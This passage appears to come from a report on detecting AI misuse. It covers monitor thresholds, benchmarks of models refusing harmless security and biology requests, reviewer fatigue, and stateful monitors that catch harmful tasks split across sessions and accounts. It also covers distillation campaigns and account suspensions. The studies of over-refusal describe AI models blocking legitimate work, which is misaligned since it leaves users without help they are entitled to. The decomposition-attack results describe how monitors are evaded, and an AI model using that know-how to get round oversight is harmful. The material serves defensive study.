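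The tenfold figure doesn't show how good the trade was, because lowering a threshold blocks more of both misuse and harmless work, and OpenAI published no false positive rate alongside it. OpenAI also blocks some legitimate work deliberately. It allows only members of its trusted access scheme to run large-scale automated searches for software flaws, so the monitor may be working as intended when it stops an unverified researcher.

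OpenAI expects serious cyber misuse to take dozens or hundreds of turns, so one missed turn does limited damage. If a monitor missed 20% of harmful turns independently, the chance of it missing ten in a row would be about one in ten million. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, so OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks.

In biology, OpenAI made the model itself less cautious. It tested how the models responded without any external monitor:

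| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | 4.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate of wrongful refusals fell by 7.2 percentage points, and the rate of unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests rose by 1.5 points. If those changes applied to a million biology conversations, 10 of them dangerous, users would get about 72,000 fewer wrongful refusals and the model would give an average of 0.15 more unsafe answers. The change would be worthwhile unless one unsafe answer did more harm than about 480,000 wrongful refusals.

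In the invented weapons example, a miss was a million times as bad as a false alarm, so on those figures the change would be a mistake. But an unsafe answer reaches the user only if the external monitor misses it too. The change would be worthwhile again if the monitor caught 94.8% of the extra unsafe answers, which is its overall recall on OpenAI's biology test. That rate assumes the monitor doesn't share the model's blind spots. Real conversations are also likely to be easier than the test cases, so the true numbers on both sides are probably smaller.

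Anthropic was much more cautious with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives, which it knew would frustrate biologists, but it considered the possible harm from misuse catastrophic. This is roughly consistent with the cost rule when the required likelihood ratio is close to 1. Blocking these queries also let Anthropic release the model to everyone else without waiting for a more precise biology classifier.

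Fable 5 also had limits on helping people develop advanced language models, and at first users couldn't see when these applied. After criticism, Anthropic made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A false alarm does more harm when the limit is hidden, because a harmless user won't know to switch to another model and may trust a worse answer.

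### Effects on security and biology researchers

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All 2,390 requests were for authorised defence, so every refusal was a false alarm. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They most often refused requests to make a system more secure (43.8%), followed by requests for malware analysis (34.3%), and refused no requests to analyse logs.

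Vocabulary seems to have mattered a lot. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when the user said the work was authorised (21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% of the others). When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

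One explanation is the likelihood ratio. Anyone can claim to be authorised, and if attackers do so more often than honest users, the claim is evidence of misuse. For honest users to benefit from their status, the service has to verify it outside the conversation, as trusted access schemes do.

These results come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how often current models refuse. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague advice as a refusal and used text patterns to find it. They measured refusals by the models themselves rather than by external monitors, but either kind can leave a user without help during an attack.

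*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests. The requests came in groups of three that differed mainly in the target. In one group, the three requests were for proteins that bind to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

Neither extreme shows good judgement. Kimi K2.6, at the top, refused nearly everything. DeepSeek V3.2, near the bottom, refused only 1 of 75 attempts at requests written to be plainly harmful. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

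J gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of recall. With a base rate of one in 100,000, that weighting is right only if a miss is about 100,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. J also counts refusing a dual-use request as correct, although a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of an antidote. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and were interested in which models can reliably run biology research.

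A refusal can stop an automated research process altogether. If a process has ten steps and each has an independent 5% chance of a wrongful refusal, about 40% of runs will fail to finish. A false positive rate that chat users would hardly notice can therefore make a model unusable as an agent.

Better safeguards don't always cause more false alarms. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that how often they complied with dangerous biology requests varied by more than 90 percentage points, yet most models answered the large majority of harmless requests. OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-5.5 refused far fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.4 while handling the most dangerous ones almost as safely. Changing a monitor's threshold trades false alarms against missed misuse, but better training can reduce one without increasing the other.

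### What mostly false alerts do to reviewers

A high share of false alerts can make human reviewers less careful. Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting a detector once half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of power stations and factories, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. Fourteen said their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The paper also describes the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool spotted the malware and a team in Bangalore passed on the alert, but the team in Minneapolis took no action. Past false alarms may have made the Minneapolis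 team sceptical, though the case doesn't prove it.

An earlier study had found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and found a possible explanation. Many alerts that outsiders would call false were what the analysts called benign triggers, meaning that the tool had correctly detected something the organisation had a good reason for. For example, a tool might flag outdated software on an old system that the company knowingly keeps running. Such alerts still take time to check, but the remedy is to give the tool more information about the organisation rather than to change its threshold. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should study false positives as closely as true ones.

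Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that a nine-person security team at a US supercomputing centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, although software handled some automatically from 2020. Only 0.01% of alerts related to successful attacks. About 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% came from real attacks that failed. Precision was therefore either 0.01% or at least 27%, depending on whether a failed attack counts as a true alarm. An AI service has to decide the same thing about alerts on users who ask for prohibited help and are refused.

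Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. Lowering a threshold doesn't help detect activity that the monitor doesn't cover. The centre's network was unusually open to outside researchers, so these figures may not apply to an ordinary company.

Psychologists have studied a related problem in people who search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of images did.

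*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of how people search images for rare and common targets. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. The true effect may be smaller than the average, since small studies tended to report larger effects. It may also differ for reviewing conversations, which is a different task from searching images.

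If the same thing happens to people who review AI misuse, they will demand more evidence as true alerts become rarer. This is partly sensible, because the cost rule also requires more evidence when true alerts are rarer. But the rule requires less evidence when a miss would do great harm, and a reviewer who has just dismissed hundreds of harmless conversations may adjust for the rarity but not for the harm.

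Even attentive reviewers make mistakes. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, a 2026 field study, tested 12 employees of a security operations centre on real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% correctly but could seldom justify their judgements correctly. Suppose a reviewer was right about 83% of both true and false alerts. Given the 9 true and 500 false alerts from the earlier example, the reviewer would confirm about 7 true ones and 85 false ones, for a precision of 8%. If an automated second check had first cut the queue to 8 true alerts and 5 false ones, the same reviewer would reach a precision of about 89%. Together, the two checks and the reviewer would catch 67% of the misuse.

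## How is misuse detected when it is spread over many requests or accounts?

A second check can help only if the first had a reason to raise an alert. Some harmful projects consist entirely of requests that an honest person might make, and the harm appears only when someone combines the answers. To find these projects, a monitor has to look at several requests together, and sometimes at several accounts.

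### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives two real examples. In January 2025 an attacker blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In the other case, fraudsters applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, both common requests.

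A provider that looked at the requests together and saw one group writing applications for many different invented people would have had strong evidence of fraud. But the Las Vegas questions, even when read together, could have come from someone who shoots at exploding targets as a hobby.

Brown and colleagues also measured how much a user can gain by splitting up a task. They produced 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weak model divided each question into innocent-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the figure rose to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 3% to 46%. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, but GPT-5 also agreed to answer 48.3% of the parts, compared with about 1% of the whole questions.

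A monitor that keeps a record of a user's earlier requests can combine weak evidence from each of them, using the likelihood ratio introduced in the previous section. Suppose a harmful project consists of eight requests, each of which an attacker is only twice as likely to send as any other user. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, a single request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to about one in 50,000, which is too low to justify any action. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, all eight together have a likelihood ratio of 2⁸, or 256, and the chance rises to about one in 390, which might justify a closer look.

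Requests are rarely independent, though. A student on a network security course might ask all eight in one evening, so the last four add little evidence of misuse beyond the first four. If the eight requests come from eight accounts, a monitor that judges each account separately will never estimate the probability of misuse at more than one in 50,000.

### Rereading the conversation as it grows

When all the requests are in one conversation, the monitor can reread the whole conversation each time something new arrives. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues built a cumulative monitor of this kind in June 2025. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes it as a language model that reads everything the user and the tools have contributed and estimates the probability that the user has a harmful goal. The monitor updates this estimate with every new message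 and raises an alert when it passes a threshold.

Chen Yueh-Han's team tested the idea on harmful tasks split into smaller requests, and people checked the results. The AI agent part of their collection has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task has between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

Rereading the whole conversation each time a message arrives can take a lot of computation. Over a conversation of 70 messages, the monitor would read 1 + 2 + … + 70, or 2,485, messages instead of the 70 it would read if it read each one once. A provider can avoid much of this work by storing the monitor's intermediate calculations or keeping a running summary, but a summary may leave out a detail that only becomes important later.

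### When the first alert comes

An alert about a phishing attack is of limited use after the passwords are stolen. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a benchmark that measures whether a monitor raises an alert and when it first does so. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, and the researchers tested 17 monitor configurations on it.

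In one of the transcripts, a user has an agent carry out a phishing attack. The agent drafts a fake email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects passwords, logs in with them and finally mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The benchmark gives credit for a first alert at message t only if

E ≤ t ≤ O

where E is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful (25 here) and O is the step that achieves the overall goal (68 here). An alert at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late. In the median transcript of a split-up task, this window is ten messages long.

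The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. These are the results for split-up tasks when the language model Gemma 4 acted as the monitor:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Area under the curve | Harmful conversations flagged | First alert inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Everything so far, judging the overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
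| Everything so far, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model call picks out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| User messages and tool results, with one of Chen Yueh-Han's prompts | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the share of harmful conversations that the monitor missed from about 22% to between 4% and 6%. But even the best monitor placed its first alert inside the window only half the time, and almost all the badly timed alerts were early. The researchers examined a sample of 21 early alerts and found that the monitors had often reacted to preparatory steps, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened.

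Whether an early alert is a mistake depends on what the service does with it. Pramod and colleagues count it as a failure because it would interrupt an agent before there is good reason to. Yet if the user is preparing a phishing attack, stopping the agent a few messages sooner does no harm. The monitor that judged overall intent produced most of its early alerts on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, which hardly seems like an error. Accepting alerts up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

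In their other test, whose result is harder to dismiss, the researchers edited copies of the harmful conversations so that the agent refused to go along with the user. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that were supposed to judge its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most models. The flags seem to depend partly on how alarming a conversation sounds. A provider may well want to know about a user who asks for a phishing attack and is refused, but it should not confuse that user with one who succeeded.

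Monitors that judge overall intent also did badly on a different threat, in which an outsider hides a harmful instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. The user's intentions are innocent in these cases, so the area under the curve for the second monitor in the table fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. The monitor that read the same text but judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985.

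The benchmark is better for comparing monitors than for predicting how they would perform in a live service. A 10% false positive rate would be far too high for most services. The researchers chose the thresholds for the timing scores on the same data they used for testing. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, Gemma's timing scores on split-up tasks fell by about 12 points on average. A single AI model wrote the agents' side of every conversation, and other models labelled where the harm began. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models agreed on the exact message where it began 67.5% of the time.

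### A monitor that compares accounts

Cumulative monitors don't help when the parts of a task arrive in separate conversations or from separate accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a stateful monitor for this problem, meaning one that remembers earlier requests and judges new ones together with them. It works in five steps:

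1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the new request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the same text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. **Assign.** The system compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar earlier requests, and puts the request in the closest one. If none is close enough, the request starts a new cluster.
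4. **Accumulate.** The cluster keeps the request and its score, whichever account it came from, and drops duplicates.
5. **Escalate.** If the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a second model reads the new request next to the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it. The second model also checks any request that looks fairly suspicious by itself but not bad enough to refuse outright.

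The third step uses a simple calculation. If e is the list for the new request and c_j is the centre of cluster j, the system chooses the cluster with the largest value of

e · c_j

which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation. With a million conversations in 5,000 clusters, each new request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping everything from scratch would take hundreds of billions.

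The system decides whether a cluster has enough evidence by adding up its k highest suspicion scores and comparing the total with a threshold. It also requires k earlier entries to pass a minimum score. For example, if k is 5 and the threshold is 2.5, five requests from five accounts, each with a score of 0.55, add up to 2.75 and trigger a check, even though a monitor that blocks at 0.9 would let them all through. The cumulative sum for stolen keys works the same way, except that it adds small excesses from different days instead of different accounts.

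A full cluster doesn't show that one person is behind it, because hundreds of students doing the same security exercise would also send similar, mildly suspicious requests. The system therefore has a second model read the text and decide, and saves money by using that model rarely. About 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the standard monitor alone.

### Results with more harmless traffic

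Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on attacks spread out in this way, using tasks from hacking competitions. A weak AI model solved none of a set of difficult tasks alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them by directing separate sessions of the stronger GPT-5.2, each of which saw only a fragment. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack contained in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate sessions.

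The researchers then mixed 50 such attacks into harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Stateful monitor: attacks caught | Its false positive rate | Standard monitor: attacks caught | Its false positive rate |
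|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, stateful monitor set to flag more | 85.0% | 4.30% | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At every setting, the stateful monitor caught more attacks for the same number of false alarms, or the same number of attacks with fewer false alarms. It also caught them roughly 30% earlier. The drop from over 80% to 65.8% partly reflects the stricter false positive rate used in the second row. The third row shows the effect of the extra traffic more fairly. To catch about 85% of attacks, the monitor had to flag 4.30% of harmless conversations when there were 100 for each harmful one, compared with around 3% or less when there were 10.

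Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over a standard monitor narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. One likely reason is that more innocent requests end up in the same clusters as the attack. Even in the harder test, about one conversation in 100 was part of an attack, and real misuse of this kind is probably far rarer. The harmless traffic came mostly from ordinary programming and web tasks, so security professionals, whose requests look most like an attack, might set off more false alarms than the test traffic did.

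A false-alarm rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 refusals for every million harmless conversations, on top of those from the service's other monitors. Two figures from Anthropic help in judging whether that is too high for a live service, though neither is directly comparable. Its latest weapons classifiers would have refused about 0.05% of live requests, roughly a thirtieth of 1.47%, but Brown and colleagues counted conversations, which contain many requests. If each conversation had 20 requests and false alarms struck them independently, a rate of 0.05% per request would affect about 1% of conversations. The real figure is likely to be lower, because false alarms probably cluster in the same conversations. Anthropic also expected its checks on Claude Fable 5 to affect up to 5% of sessions, but those checks usually switched the user to another model, whereas the stateful monitor refuses the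 request.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Over two months, six testers attacked it using more than 1,000 user IDs, and the researchers revised the design in response as they went. People who try to get past a safeguard tend to reuse variations of the same attempt, even after changing accounts. The more related activity the monitor had seen in other sessions, the more often it flagged a harmful request. Extra text within a single conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens.

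### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a real operation of the kind this monitor is meant to catch. According to Brown and colleagues, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. Software outside Claude split the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security, such as mapping a system or checking whether login details were valid. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

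The names of target organisations could link sessions that look innocent individually, as long as the monitor has access to those names and can compare them across sessions. A company's security team has good reason to map its own network and check its own passwords, but no obvious reason to do so for thirty unrelated organisations. A security testing firm with many clients would produce a similar pattern, which is one reason for providers to check such firms in advance.

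Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to a suspected state-sponsored group. In September 2026 it reported that the same method had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including people acting alone. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of it. The method is therefore weaker evidence of who is responsible, since two unconnected criminals with the same free toolkit will send Claude similar requests.

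Anthropic concluded that several groups of data thieves were part of one operation because their methods and aims were similar, even though they used different tools and seemed unrelated. It suspects that they belong to a criminal collective called ShinyHunters. A link inferred from similar behaviour is less certain than one based on evidence such as a shared payment card.

### Signals that link accounts

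Account linkage is evidence that several accounts belong to one person or group. Most of it comes from account records and connections instead of the text of requests. Nearly every signal has an innocent explanation too:

| Accounts share | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A payment card | One person pays for all of them | A company buys accounts for its staff |
| An internet address | They use the same connection | A university, an office or a privacy service |
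| Timing | One program controls them | People in one time zone start work together |
| Nearly identical prompts | One program writes them | A popular app or a published template |
| Technical details attached to requests | The same software or machine sends them | The default settings of a common tool |
| Sign-up pattern | Someone created them in bulk | A new class of students joins |

The base-rate problem is even worse for links between accounts than for conversations, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. A service with ten million accounts has about 50 trillion pairs. A signal that wrongly linked one pair in a billion would still produce 50,000 false links.

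False links can also form chains. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares an address with a third, a simple program will put all three in one group. A single address used by a large university could therefore put thousands of strangers' accounts in one group. An investigator can reduce the risk by requiring several unrelated signals and by giving less weight to common ones, since a card shared by three accounts is much better evidence of a link than an address shared by 30,000.

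### How Anthropic traced the copying campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. An enthusiastic programmer might have that many, so a limit on each account's usage could easily have missed many of the accounts.

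| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing; request details led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request details matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request details and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

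Shared payments and synchronised traffic suggest that one operator controls a group of accounts, but they don't identify the operator. To identify operators, Anthropic relied on details that pointed to particular people or companies. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same operators on their own platforms.

The text of the requests also helped with detection. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which is a normal request. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

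The campaigns' efficiency also produced detectable patterns. Anthropic believes DeepSeek spread its traffic evenly over its accounts partly to get answers faster and more reliably, and this coordination made the timing stand out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Honest customers also rush to try new models, so the switch would be weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger evidence when accounts that already share other signals switch together.

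The companies generally bought access from resellers, which makes links between accounts harder to interpret. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. In a later case, Anthropic traced an account's logins to connections also used by a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. More than a dozen unconnected customers were using that one account. A provider that links a reseller's accounts has good grounds to close them, but it can't assume that everyone using them had the same purpose.

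### Later cases and the Chinese response

Anthropic has since reported much larger campaigns. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic told two US senators in June 2026 that people affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In its September report, Anthropic put the total at over 151 million exchanges for May to July and cited more than 3,500 accounts for the busiest day. The periods overlap only partly, and the two reports may count accounts differently. Such estimates also depend on which accounts investigators have linked by the time they publish.

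Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests, the signature mentioned earlier, also allowed Anthropic to link accounts and attribute all the activity to one coordinated effort. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts were also passing on requests from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which is another sign that an account's operator and its customer may be different.

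Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for other companies in the same report. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times its February figure, though some of that increase may come from better detection. The article also says that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, rotated 273 accounts to make 770,609 exchanges in ten days. That is about 280 a day per account, which again might not look unusual for a single customer.

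Sometimes a company has no accounts to detect because it obtains Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. Resellers often save their customers' conversations, which other companies can then obtain. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's allegation that SenseTime trained a model on Claude conversations bought from data vendors.

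A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

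When the same newspaper covered the June letter, Alibaba had not answered its request for comment. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who considers the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

These replies mostly concern whether distillation is legitimate, and they offer no alternative explanation for the shared payments, the synchronised traffic or the fixed prompt. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and holds the account records, so outsiders have to take much of its attribution on trust.

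Other organisations have made similar accusations. Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Google described copying attempts in February, including one that sent 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory about Chinese companies. According to MeriTalk, it names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the copying goes back to at least late 2024. The advisory makes the general accusation more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own data.

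Providers that work together can find links between accounts that none of them could find alone, because an operator may use the same card or connection at several companies. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about copying attempts. Anthropic has asked Congress to make such sharing easier because it believes competition law currently hinders it.

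### What happens when nothing links the accounts

All these cases depended on investigators finding some connection between accounts or sessions. In August 2026, Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service that can't reliably link accounts can't both give strong protection against tasks split across accounts and keep wrongful blocks rare.

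Identity checks can supply some of the missing links. They also make new accounts more expensive, but as explained earlier, this does little to stop an attacker who needs only a few.

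## What happens after an alert, and what records does that require?

Most alerts are false when misuse is rare, so an alert is only a reason to look more closely. The provider then has to decide whether the alert is correct, what to do about the account and what to tell its owner. These decisions depend on records of what the user did, which many customers don't want the provider to keep.

### From alert to decision

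OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence on ChatGPT. The same sequence would suit most kinds of misuse:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
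3. The reviewer dismisses the alert, decides that the user broke the rules, or passes the case on for a more detailed investigation.
4. If the user's conduct justifies a ban, OpenAI closes the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.
5. In the few cases that go to a detailed investigation, staff use structured criteria to assess the risk of real-world harm and decide whether to tell the police.

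Reviewers can't read every alert immediately, so they have to choose which to read first. A simple method is to rank alerts by the probability that each is correct multiplied by the harm if it is. A spam alert with a 60% chance of being correct and $2 of potential harm scores $1.20. A stolen-key alert with only a 1% chance of being correct scores $1,000 if the theft could cost the key's owner $100,000 a day, so it should come first.

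Reviewers need the surrounding conversation because an automated system may detect an alarming message without identifying why the user wrote it. A message about hiding a body looks less alarming after forty messages about the plot of a crime novel. But someone planning a murder could also claim to be writing a novel, so the reviewer may need to look at the user's other conversations too.

### The range of responses

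A provider can respond in several ways, and it can combine them:

| Response | Effect | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The user learns that they may have broken a rule | The violation is minor or may be a misunderstanding |
| Slower service | A lower rate limit reduces how much the account can do | The volume is suspicious and someone is investigating |
| Weaker model or stricter refusals | The user loses only the riskiest help | The requests could be harmless or dangerous |
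| Temporary suspension | All use stops for a time | Serious harm could happen before the review is finished |
| Ban | The user loses the account | The provider has confirmed serious or repeated misuse |
| Sharing indicators | Other companies can look for the same operation | The operation uses several services |
| Referral to police | The authorities can investigate offline | Someone may be in danger |

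OpenAI says a warning doesn't restrict an account by itself, but further violations may lead to closure. It handles suspected account theft separately. In those cases the owner is the victim, and needs to change the password and replace any exposed keys. If a provider attributed the thief's requests to the owner, it would punish the wrong person.

Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so a business can receive a warning because of what its own customers typed. The business can act on the warning only if it can tell which customer was responsible. Identifying that customer is one use for the safety identifiers described earlier.

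GPT-6 Astra applies stricter refusals to users flagged as potentially high risk, a measure between a warning and a suspension. A flagged programmer could still get help with a website but might have trouble getting help with a tool that tests passwords. This does less harm than a suspension if the flag is wrong, so OpenAI can reasonably use it on weaker evidence. But a user who doesn't know about the flag has no reason to appeal, and may conclude that the model is bad at security work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) doesn't explain how long a flag lasts or whether OpenAI tells the user.

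Sharing indicators can stop an operation from moving to another provider. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published the operators' web domains and a network address, but gave the publishers' app-store identities only to Apple and Google. It also told other AI companies how the studio was using their models. If one company wrongly flags an innocent user and shares the name, several others may act against that user too. Sharing the evidence along with the name lets each company check the finding for itself.

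### Belo and the suspension of a whole company

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* describes the notice, in which Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected a high volume of signals of prohibited use and that its team had reviewed them to confirm the finding. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained that the company did not know which rule it had allegedly broken and could appeal only through a Google form.

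Anthropic later restored the accounts. Molina wrote that the case was apparently a false positive and credited the restoration to the attention his complaint received on X. NDTV reports no explanation from Anthropic, so the cause of the error isn't publicly known. If Molina is right, the human review missed the error. A reviewer who sees only the messages the classifier selected may repeat its mistake, just as two similar classifiers do. A reviewer who also knew what Belo does and how its staff normally use Claude would have had a better chance of catching it.

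The mistake did much more harm because the suspension affected so many people. Staff lost access to their conversation histories and to the connections between Claude and their other software. Suppose a day without Claude costs a 60-person company $20,000, and stopping the suspected misuse would prevent $1,000 of harm. Under the cost rule described earlier, suspending everyone is worthwhile only if the chance of misuse exceeds about 95%. Suspending one employee costs about $333, so if all the suspicious activity came from that person, a 25% chance of misuse would be enough to justify suspending them.

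Suspending a whole group makes more sense when the same people control all its accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was building software for attack drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, but the team could have moved the drone project to any of them. In a 60-person company, one employee's misuse is much weaker evidence that the others will misuse their accounts.

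Belo needed to know which rule Anthropic thought it had broken, when, and from which accounts. With that information, it could have checked its own records and perhaps explained the activity within hours. It also needed a person to contact and a way to retrieve its data. Unless the signals pointed to serious and immediate harm, Anthropic could have asked for an explanation before cutting everyone off.

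Under Anthropic's current instructions, members of an organisation that it has paused for unusual activity can request a review from the login screen. Banned users can export their data, though Anthropic may limit what they get depending on the violation. Anthropic also warns that replies to appeals are slower than normal, which matters a lot to a company that can't work in the meantime.

### Biology research with unclear intent

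The biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report were very different. In May 2026 the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, better at spreading and escaping the immune system. This kind of research can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

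Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of subject and institution. It found that the request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the US and used a service under which Anthropic kept no text. Its developers had also arranged for another company's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse.

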